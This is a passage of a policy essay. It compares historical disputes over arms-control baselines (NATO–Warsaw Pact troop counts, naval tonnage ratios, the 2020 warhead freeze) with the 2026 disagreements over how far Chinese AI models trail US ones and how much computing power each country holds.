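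On 5 December 1985 NATO dropped the demand. It proposed that 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers leave within a year and that neither alliance increase its forces for three years. In a statement of July 1986, the US government said NATO had set aside a "longstanding requirement" in order to meet Eastern concerns (Reagan Library, 1986). In February 1986 the Pact proposed withdrawing 6,500 Americans and 11,500 Soviets. After 12 years of talks, the alliances were proposing the same Soviet withdrawal, and their figures for the American one differed by 1,500.

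NATO and the Warsaw Pact still disagreed about verification. NATO wanted 30 inspections a year, permanent posts to count soldiers entering and leaving the area, and detailed information on the remaining forces, down to the strength of each battalion. The Pact called these demands exorbitant. It offered three or four posts but exempted the Soviet units that rotated in and out every few months, and it refused to describe the structure and location of its units. It said it could accept stricter verification only if the first withdrawals included weapons, which NATO wanted to postpone. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

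The Pact still refused after NATO stopped requiring an agreed count before signature, but this does not settle whether the data dispute was the cause. NATO had moved the count to about a year after the agreement took effect, when each side would have had to declare its forces in detail and admit inspectors to check. If the Pact really had 960,000 soldiers after declaring 805,000, the inspectors might well have found out. One would expect the same refusal from an alliance with troops to hide and from one that disliked inspectors.

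The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* (1986) criticized the offer from the opposite side. It called dropping the data requirement perhaps NATO's most damaging concession, because without an agreed starting figure it would be much harder to verify the remaining forces. The Foundation also thought soldiers were the wrong thing to count. They are easy to compare on paper, but tanks and aircraft matter more in a surprise attack, and soldiers are so hard to count that American intelligence had argued in the early 1970s against using them as the measure.

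### Was the count the cause?

In 1981 Brady called the difference between cutting 105,000 troops and cutting 260,000 central to the data issue, and thought the talks could not progress unless Moscow moved towards the Western position. Lellouche and Paolini came to think that the argument over data served mainly "to cover up the deadlock". They point out that troop numbers in the area kept changing anyway. The United States added more than 40,000 in West Germany while the negotiators were arguing over the figures for 1976.

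East German military archives opened after the Cold War give some support to the second view. Christoph Bluth, a professor of international studies at Leeds, used them to study the Pact's approach to the talks and found that it sought to preserve its own advantages while constraining West Germany's armed forces. This fits the Pact's demands in Vienna. Under its plan for proportional cuts within each alliance, West Germany would have provided about 45,000 of the 91,000 soldiers that NATO had to remove. Until 1980 the Pact also wanted a separate ceiling for each country, so that West Germany could not replace Belgian or British troops who went home. NATO rejected both ideas for reasons unrelated to the number of Polish troops.

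If the Pact wanted to keep an advantage, an agreed count would have made its position harder to defend but would not have made it more willing to give up that advantage. The archives also cast doubt on whether it knew it was ahead. Bluth found that by the 1980s Soviet military leaders thought the conventional balance was shifting towards the West. A 1987 Pact document listed 73 divisions and 16 brigades for the Pact against 71 divisions and 76 brigades for NATO, but rated NATO one and a half times as strong because Pact divisions were smaller. A general who believed this had little reason to accept larger cuts than NATO's, even if he knew that NATO had counted his soldiers correctly.

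The West was not eager for an agreement either. According to the Heritage Foundation, American government studies in the early 1970s had found that conventional forces in Europe needed to grow, and that an agreement in Vienna would make the imbalance worse. Congress was less likely to bring troops home while the talks continued, so Washington benefited from negotiating even without an agreement. This resembles what Evangelista called Deadlock in the disarmament talks of the 1950s.

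The best comparison is with the negotiations that followed, which began in March 1989 and dealt mainly with weapons. The two alliances disagreed about weapons at least as much as they had about soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* gives both sides' figures for tanks. NATO counted 51,500 for the Pact and 16,424 for itself, while the Pact counted 59,470 for itself and 30,690 for NATO. The Pact's figure for its own tanks was higher than NATO's because it included light tanks. NATO proposed bringing both sides down to 95 percent of NATO's level, so the Pact would give up 44 tanks for every NATO tank by NATO's count and 20 by its own. This exchange was far more lopsided than the one in Vienna, yet the talks produced a treaty in 1990, because by then Soviet leaders had accepted that they should remove their advantages.

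The dispute over troop data was an obstacle at the Vienna talks from 1976 to 1985 because NATO insisted on settling the figures first. But the alliances probably could not have agreed even with a perfect count, since they wanted different things from the treaty and at least one of them would not accept serious inspection.

### The ships that were not finished

The naval powers at the Washington conference of 1921–22 had an easier task because nobody could hide a battleship, but they could still calculate different ratios from the same fleets. Hughes's opening speech gave the tonnage of the ships each country would keep, the old ones it would scrap and the new ones it would stop building. Adding these figures up in different ways shows how much the ratios depended on the unfinished ships.

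| Ships counted | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, without the *Mutsu* | 728,000 | 460,000 | 63% |
| Finished ships, with the *Mutsu* | 728,000 | 493,000 | 68% |
| All ships, with unfinished ones at full size | 1,346,000 | 749,000 | 56% |

The United States had 15 capital ships under construction and Japan had far fewer, so counting unfinished ships lowered Japan's strength relative to the United States. The Americans counted each unfinished ship in proportion to the work already done, which put Japan near 60 percent of American strength. The Japanese wanted to count only ships that could fight, which brought them close to the 70 percent they were asking for.

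Japan's naval planners, however, had settled on 70 percent years before the conference. They reasoned that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about 50 percent stronger than the defenders to be sure of winning, so a Japanese fleet with 70 percent of America's strength would be just large enough to stop it. The argument about unfinished ships gave them a way to defend a figure they had chosen on strategic grounds.

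The Americans knew that Tokyo was prepared to take less, because their codebreakers had read a telegram of 28 November 1921 telling the Japanese delegation to try for 65 percent and, if that failed, to accept 60 in return for a limit on fortifications in the Pacific. Herbert Yardley, who ran the codebreaking office, later published the story. Hughes held out for 60 percent and got it, and the three powers agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The fortification limit was a substantial gain for Japan, since an American fleet without strong bases nearby would be much less dangerous whatever its tonnage.

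The dispute over the *Mutsu* was easy to settle. Japan kept the ship and scrapped an older battleship, the *Settsu*. In return, the United States finished two of its new ships and scrapped two old ones, while Britain was allowed to build two. The settlement did not require the delegations to decide whether the *Mutsu* had been a finished ship in November 1921.

### A yardstick for cruisers

The Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers, the smaller and faster warships that protected trade routes or raided them. Its only limits on cruisers were a maximum of 10,000 tons per ship and eight inches for guns. Britain, Japan and the United States met in Geneva in 1927 to limit total cruiser tonnage. The British and Americans had already accepted in principle that their navies should be equal, but they could not agree on what equality meant for cruisers.

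Britain had a worldwide empire and many naval bases. Its admirals said they needed about 70 cruisers, most of them small ships with six-inch guns. The United States had few bases and wanted large cruisers with eight-inch guns that could sail a long way without refuelling. If the treaty limited only total tonnage, the Americans could put all of theirs into large ships, and the British feared these would outgun their small ones. If it limited the large ships separately, the Americans would have to build small ships they did not want. The conference broke up in August after six weeks.

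In April 1929 Hugh Gibson, the ambassador who would later read out Hoover's disarmament plan, suggested that the two navies adjust each ship's tonnage for its age and the size of its guns, rather than compare ships by weight alone. Hoover called this a "yardstick". It would have served the same purpose as H100-equivalents, the unit analysts now use to add up different AI chips.

Suppose the yardstick took 30 percent off a ship's tonnage for having six-inch guns and another 2 percent for each year of age. (These percentages are only for illustration, as Washington did not publish its formula at the time.) An American cruiser of the *Omaha* class weighed 7,050 tons and had six-inch guns. At six years old it would count as

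7,050 × 0.70 × 0.88 ≈ 4,340 tons

Under this yardstick, a new 10,000-ton cruiser with eight-inch guns would count at its full tonnage and equal 2.3 *Omahas*, compared with 1.4 by weight alone. If the deduction for smaller guns were 15 percent instead of 30, it would equal 1.9.

The choice of percentage mattered a good deal when the two governments compared whole fleets. By September 1929 Britain wanted 146,800 tons of large-gun cruisers and 192,200 tons of small-gun ones, while the United States wanted 210,000 and 105,500 tons. If the ships' age is ignored, which fleet counts as stronger depends on how much a ton of small-gun cruiser is worth relative to a ton of large-gun cruiser.

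| Value of one ton of small-gun cruiser | American fleet | British fleet | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ton | 315,500 | 339,000 | Britain by 23,500 |
| 0.8 tons | 294,400 | 300,600 | Britain by 6,200 |
| 0.6 tons | 273,300 | 262,100 | United States by 11,200 |

The fleets are equal at a yardstick value of about 0.73. An American admiral could honestly argue for a higher figure and a British one for a lower, since each would then be entitled to more ships. Neither could prove his case by experiment, because the right figure depends on where the ships fight, in what weather and at what range, so the dispute over ships became a dispute over the figure.

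Instead of using a general yardstick, the London treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into two classes, according to whether their guns were larger than 6.1 inches, and set a tonnage limit for each country in each class. The United States could have 180,000 tons of large-gun cruisers and 143,500 tons of small-gun ones. Britain kept the figures it had asked for, a total of 339,000 tons. Age mattered only in the rules on when a country could replace a ship.

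One clause did contain an exchange rate. The United States could give up any of its last three large-gun cruisers, of 10,000 tons each, and build 15,166 tons of small-gun cruisers for each one. This makes a ton of small-gun cruiser worth about 0.66 tons of large-gun cruiser, and at that rate the two fleets in the treaty are equal to within half a percent. But the arithmetic suggests that the negotiators chose the rate to make the total tonnages match, so it was probably not an independent yardstick. If the United States gave up all three ships, its total would come to 339,000 tons, exactly the same as Britain's.

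The changes since 1927 were mostly political. Ramsay MacDonald's new Labour government wanted an agreement with the United States and persuaded the Admiralty to accept 50 cruisers instead of 70. Hoover overruled admirals who insisted on 21 large-gun cruisers and settled for 18. Those concessions left a gap of a few ships, which the negotiators could split. The yardstick probably helped by giving both leaders a reason to reopen the talks and a respectable explanation for accepting unequal fleets as equal. The Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9.

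Having several classes of ship also let governments choose which ratio to emphasise at home. Japan again wanted 70 percent of American strength. It received 60 percent in large-gun cruisers, 70 percent in destroyers and equality in submarines, which came to 69.75 percent across all the classes whose total tonnage the treaty limited for the first time. The United States also promised to delay its last three large-gun cruisers so Japan would stay above 60 percent in that class for several years. These terms were enough for the Japanese government to ratify the treaty, though many of its naval officers never forgave it.

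### A freeze without a number

In October 2020 the United States and Russia came close to a freeze on all their nuclear warheads, but neither stated how many warheads that was. New START, due to expire the following February, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, and counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. It did not limit warheads in storage or those for short-range weapons, of which American officials believed Russia had up to 2,000.

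The Trump administration wanted to cover these too. On 16 October President Putin proposed extending New START for a year without conditions, and Washington rejected this because it did not include a freeze. Four days later the Russian foreign ministry said Moscow was willing to extend the treaty for a year and to join the United States in a political commitment to freeze warhead numbers for that year, provided Washington added no further demands. The State Department welcomed the offer and said it was ready to meet immediately to complete a verifiable agreement.

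American negotiators also demanded verification, which meant that the two sides would define a warhead, declare how many they had and allow some means of checking. Russian officials replied that they had offered a one-year political promise and would not accept warhead inspections as part of it.

The definition of a warhead could have changed the baseline for the freeze by thousands. The United States later disclosed that its stockpile held 3,750 warheads in September 2020. About 2,000 more had been retired and were waiting to be dismantled. If retired warheads counted, the American baseline was about 5,750, and the United States could have built new warheads as fast as it dismantled old ones. If they did not count, the freeze would have needed a rule for when a warhead stopped counting. Russia published no total, and outside analysts put its stockpile at roughly 4,300.

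Washington and Moscow could still have written the freeze in words rather than numbers, as they did for missile launchers in 1972. But while satellites could detect new silos, they cannot see a warhead in a bunker, so an inspector would have to enter the storage site to check it. This is an especially severe form of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, and the two governments had about three months to resolve it.

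It is hard to say whether the two governments would have agreed on what a warhead was if they had had more time. The American presidential election was two weeks away, and Joe Biden had said he favoured extending New START. Moscow could expect a better offer if he won, so it had little reason to let inspectors into its warhead stores in exchange for a one-year extension. Biden did win, and two weeks after he took office the two governments extended the treaty for five years without a freeze, so they did not have to settle the definition.

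## Estimates of the US lead in AI models

Evaluators cannot measure an AI model's abilities directly, the way naval negotiators could weigh a cruiser, so they set several models the same tasks and compare their scores. Using this method, Stanford HAI and CAISI reached conflicting judgements in the spring of 2026. Stanford HAI found an American lead of 2.7 percent and called the gap effectively closed, while CAISI estimated the lead at about eight months.

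### Eight months or two

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, so CAISI could run it on servers of its own choosing. American analysts in the 1970s could not test Soviet missiles themselves.

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. It compared the results with those of American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average score on the three mathematics benchmarks.

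| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Partly | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Expert science problems (FrontierScience) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
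| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | Yes | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

To get one score per model, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are AI models. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

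p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five domains. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every 400 points of ability multiply its odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4, so its odds are about 14 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance of success and Opus 4.6 a 76 percent chance.

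The *capability lag* is the number of months between the release of the leader's model and the release of a follower's model that scores as well. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. But in DeepSeek's own tests, it scored level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The error bars are too small to explain the difference, since DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 are 199 points apart on CAISI's scale and the combined uncertainty is only about 39. The choice of benchmarks matters more, and the error bars don't account for it. DeepSeek V4 roughly matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, so someone who ran only those tests would agree with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek V4 fell far behind on the first three tests in the table.

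One reason to discount the mathematics results is that models that all score above 90 percent are hard to tell apart. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* divides the years since 2022 into eras, each with its own benchmarks, because a test that separates the best models one year may be too easy the next. CAISI's weighting is also open to question, because ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning and so counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

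Like DeepSeek, *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a more flattering estimate. It uses a composite index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, to match DeepSeek V4 with an American model released 2.2 months earlier.

### Tests that outsiders cannot see

CAISI, a US government body, wrote and scored PortBench, kept the tasks private and had not yet described it in detail. A Chinese official could reasonably question the result for those reasons.

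CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would mean it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them. Outsiders have to take this on trust, and it does not show that the tests are a fair sample of what matters. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. This is reassuring for ordinary questions, but less so for long tasks, where the result also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools and on how much text the evaluator lets it generate.

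Evaluators keep tests private because developers can train on public ones, sometimes by accident, since the questions spread across the internet. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on eight private and nine public benchmarks and finds open-weight models eight to ten months behind on the private ones but only four to six months behind on the public ones. The difference could arise because open-weight developers tune their models to well-known tests more than their competitors do. But private tests may also contain less familiar kinds of work, and 17 benchmarks are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

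The same disagreement came up again in July 2026 over GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI rated it as similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. The gap appears to have narrowed from eight months in May, but part of the change may come from the choice of tests. The July report lists results in only four domains and omits ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly.

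### Why 2.7 percent means little

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464. Arena's scores work like chess ratings. Leaving ties aside, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of its comparisons equal to

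1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 39 points means that voters prefer the US model to the Chinese one about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points (Rogelberg 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*), which corresponds to winning at least 85 percent of the time.

The 2.7 percent lead is 39 points divided by 1,464, so it depends on where Arena set the zero point of its scale. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, Opus 4.6 would still win 56 percent of the time, but its lead would become 8.4 percent. If Arena added 1,000 points, the lead would be 1.6 percent. The same calculation on CAISI's scores puts GPT-5.5 58 percent ahead of DeepSeek V4, and that figure is equally arbitrary.

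China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap between US and Chinese AI fell from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. The newspaper calls the September figure the lowest on record, although it also quotes Stanford's lower figure of 2.7 percent for March. The two series evidently use different scales.

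However it is expressed, an Arena score measures something different from CAISI's evaluation. Arena relies on people's votes, and few people can judge which model is better at breaking into a computer network, though most can say which of two travel plans they prefer. A model could therefore have a small lead in votes but a large one in difficult technical work. The two institutions also compared different Chinese models.

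### Later estimates

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is well within that range.

The uncertainty about the US lead over a single model can span much of the range of estimates. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, with a confidence interval of about 141 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3 had passed 144.6 seven and a half months earlier, in April. But an earlier OpenAI model had reached 141 in January, and xAI's Grok 4 passed 147.2 in July, so the lead could be anywhere from five to ten months, even before allowing for uncertainty about the American scores.

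The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a less favourable picture of Chinese models than the general indexes. In the main benchmark, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

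This assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score had an unusually wide error bar because it came from one benchmark. Scores on that benchmark can also differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, with an error of 0.9, in CAISI's report of 8 July, but 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later.

The evaluators also switched off safeguards that block dangerous requests to the public versions of the American models. They were measuring what each developer's models could do, which may be much more than customers can get them to do. This is probably the right comparison for an arms limitation agreement, since a government could presumably get the safeguards switched off as well.

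UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used a wider set of tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, but on the long network attacks it only matched a model almost seven months older. UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier American models and found a similar gap.

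The two newest estimates concern Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used another Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An American model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Kimi performed about as well as an American model from June on three new simulated networks.

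| Estimate | Source | What it compares | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Best model from each country, users' votes | 39 points |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, four domains | 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
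| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, cyber | 32% against about 76% on one benchmark |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models from each country | About 3% |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
| 8 December 2026 | UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber | About 4–5 months |

All these estimates put the United States ahead. Most of those expressed in months range from three to eight, a narrower disagreement than the phrases "effectively closed" and "eight months behind" suggest.

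### Which tasks

The choice of tasks can matter even within one field. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported that the model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding security flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On the Chrome benchmark, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. On a third test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attacks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' headline *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) fits the first test much better than the other two.

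Averaging more tests does not remove the problem, because someone still has to choose which tests to include. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in one Artificial Analysis index and projected that open-weight models would catch up around 3 December. Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

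### Months, points and dates

The US lead can grow in points without growing in months. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5, released in April. The lag stayed at eight months after GPT-5.5 came out, because it depends only on when an American model first reached DeepSeek V4's level. Months might be the better measure for estimating how long an American advantage will last, and points for assessing what the leader can do today.

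A given gap in index points does not always correspond to the same number of months. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. It compared those eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

Estimates of the lead also depend on the date used. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. The model was 52 days behind if measured by the first date and 64 by the second, and by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although the model had not changed. Rankings can also go out of date quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis' ranking in July to ninth by mid-September. If a treaty took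 its baseline from such a ranking, each side would want to use a date that suited it.

### Open-weight models and unreleased ones

Some of the best-known estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers let people use without releasing the parameters. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, readers often treat this as a comparison between the countries. That can mislead in both directions, because a Chinese company may have a closed model that is better than the open-weight ones, and American companies also release open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, so China led by almost three months among open-weight models.

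Outsiders also cannot test a model that its developer has not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This affects the lag in a simple way:

true lag = measured lag + US delay − Chinese delay

A lag measured from release dates is accurate only if both companies held their models equally long before releasing them. Suppose a Chinese model is released three months after a comparable American one, but the American company had held its model for four months and the Chinese company for one. The true lag is then 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months.

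An unreleased model that is better than anything on the market increases the lead in points but not the lag in months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to trusted defenders of computer systems. CAISI's chart in May covered publicly released models. By July CAISI had also tested Mythos Preview, which scored 57 percent on the Chrome benchmark, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5. The American government can therefore see some models that most outsiders cannot, and the Chinese government presumably has similar access to its own companies' models. Each government knows more about its own country's models than about the other's. In Fearon's account, secrets like these lead rivals to different estimates.

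### Who measures, and why

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on AI chips. Those controls look more successful if Chinese models are far behind. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". For these reasons, China would probably not accept CAISI as a neutral judge of which country is ahead.

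Little evidence suggests that this has distorted CAISI's capability scores. UK AISI, which works with CAISI but ran its own tests, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese models, too. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

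CAISI's freedom to publish is more doubtful. On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, writing for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had lost two leaders since April and had stopped publishing some findings on censorship and propaganda. CAISI had published such findings before. CAISI (2025) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

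CAISI still publishes capability results, including, on 17 September, an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. But Khanna also asked about press reports that some of CAISI's model assessments had been blocked. If those reports are right, the published assessments may be unrepresentative, even if each was done carefully. Khanna's letter cited an estimate from "some experts" that Chinese models were potentially three to six months behind, although CAISI had published its own estimate of eight months in May.

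In a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), congressional Republicans credit Chinese models with "near-frontier performance" but attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is true, Chinese companies may find it easier to stay a few months behind than to take the lead, but their present models would be no less capable at the tasks they can already do.

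Developers have the most obvious interest in how their models rank. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot's own benchmarks put the model about level with the best American models. Artificial Analysis gave this some support, scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 on its main index, behind only one American model, which scored 58. Z.ai, to its credit, published the tests that GLM-5.3 lost as well as the one it won.

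American developers also assess their competitors. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks, but that its safeguards were weak. The finding supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview and makes a competitor's product look dangerous. But it also gives Chinese engineers a good deal of credit, which a company interested only in advertising its lead would have avoided.

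Prominent Chinese researchers do not claim that China is ahead. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. The first figure seems too high and makes China's progress look more dramatic, since the longest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and in the fundamental design of AI systems.

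Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show much the same pattern.

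## Computing power as the baseline for a ratio or a freeze

Negotiators who cannot agree whether a Chinese model is two or eight months behind might prefer to limit *compute*, the computing power available to train and run AI models. Chips are physical objects, a few companies design most of them, and the largest data centres are visible from space. Compute also has a true zero, which benchmark scores lack, so a ratio of five to one would have a definite meaning.

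It is clear from published estimates that the United States has more compute than China, but much less clear whether it has three times as much or eight.

### What the estimates include

Analysts usually measure compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic per second. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at 15 million in January 2026, and Epoch AI's figure had reached 20 million by spring. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Applied to 20 million, these shares give the United States 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million, or about 14 in China for every 100 in the United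 States.

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written for the ChinaTalk newsletter in spring 2026, adds up China's chips by how China gets access to them. The last column of the table compares each estimate with 14.4 million for the United States.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Per 100 American units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 3 |
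| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 3 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 6 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 7 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 20 (12–33) |

Without the rented chips, China has 13 units per 100, close to the 14 from customs records. Analysts therefore roughly agree about the chips inside China, though partly because ChinaTalk takes several of its figures from Epoch AI. Most of the difference between 13 and 20 comes from whether rented chips are counted.

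The range for the total is probably too wide. It was calculated by adding up all the low figures and all the high ones, but four separate estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4 million. In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Zakaria nevertheless claims only to be within an order of magnitude.

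Older figures are even less suitable as a baseline. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated national shares of the world's capacity from a dataset that covered only 10 to 20 percent of it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as a lower bound because China discloses little.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the speech meant operations on 8-bit numbers, or 1.6 million if it meant 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast. The second figure is fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, while the first is a million lower. In a data exchange, the two governments would have to agree on the number format before they could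 tell whether their chip totals differed.

### Huawei's output

Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025 and would produce 1.5 million in 2026, which matches the number in a *Wall Street Journal* report. Nvidia would produce 5.9 million in 2026. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so in H100-equivalents Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei.

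The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 production would be nearly four times Nvidia's that year. Starting from an earlier year and allowing for Nvidia's growth would narrow the difference between the two estimates but probably not remove it. Both American institutions agree that Huawei is far behind, but they may disagree greatly about the size of the gap.

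Huawei's past output is also a poor guide to what it can make in future, because that output relied on foreign parts. Its best chip in 2025 used processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of these parts to run out in 2026, and about half of that year's chips to use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.

Some estimates leave out Chinese producers other than Huawei. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers five large chip designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. ChinaTalk attributes about 200,000 H100-equivalents to nine smaller Chinese companies, so a baseline without them would miss more than a fifth of domestic production.

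### Smuggled chips

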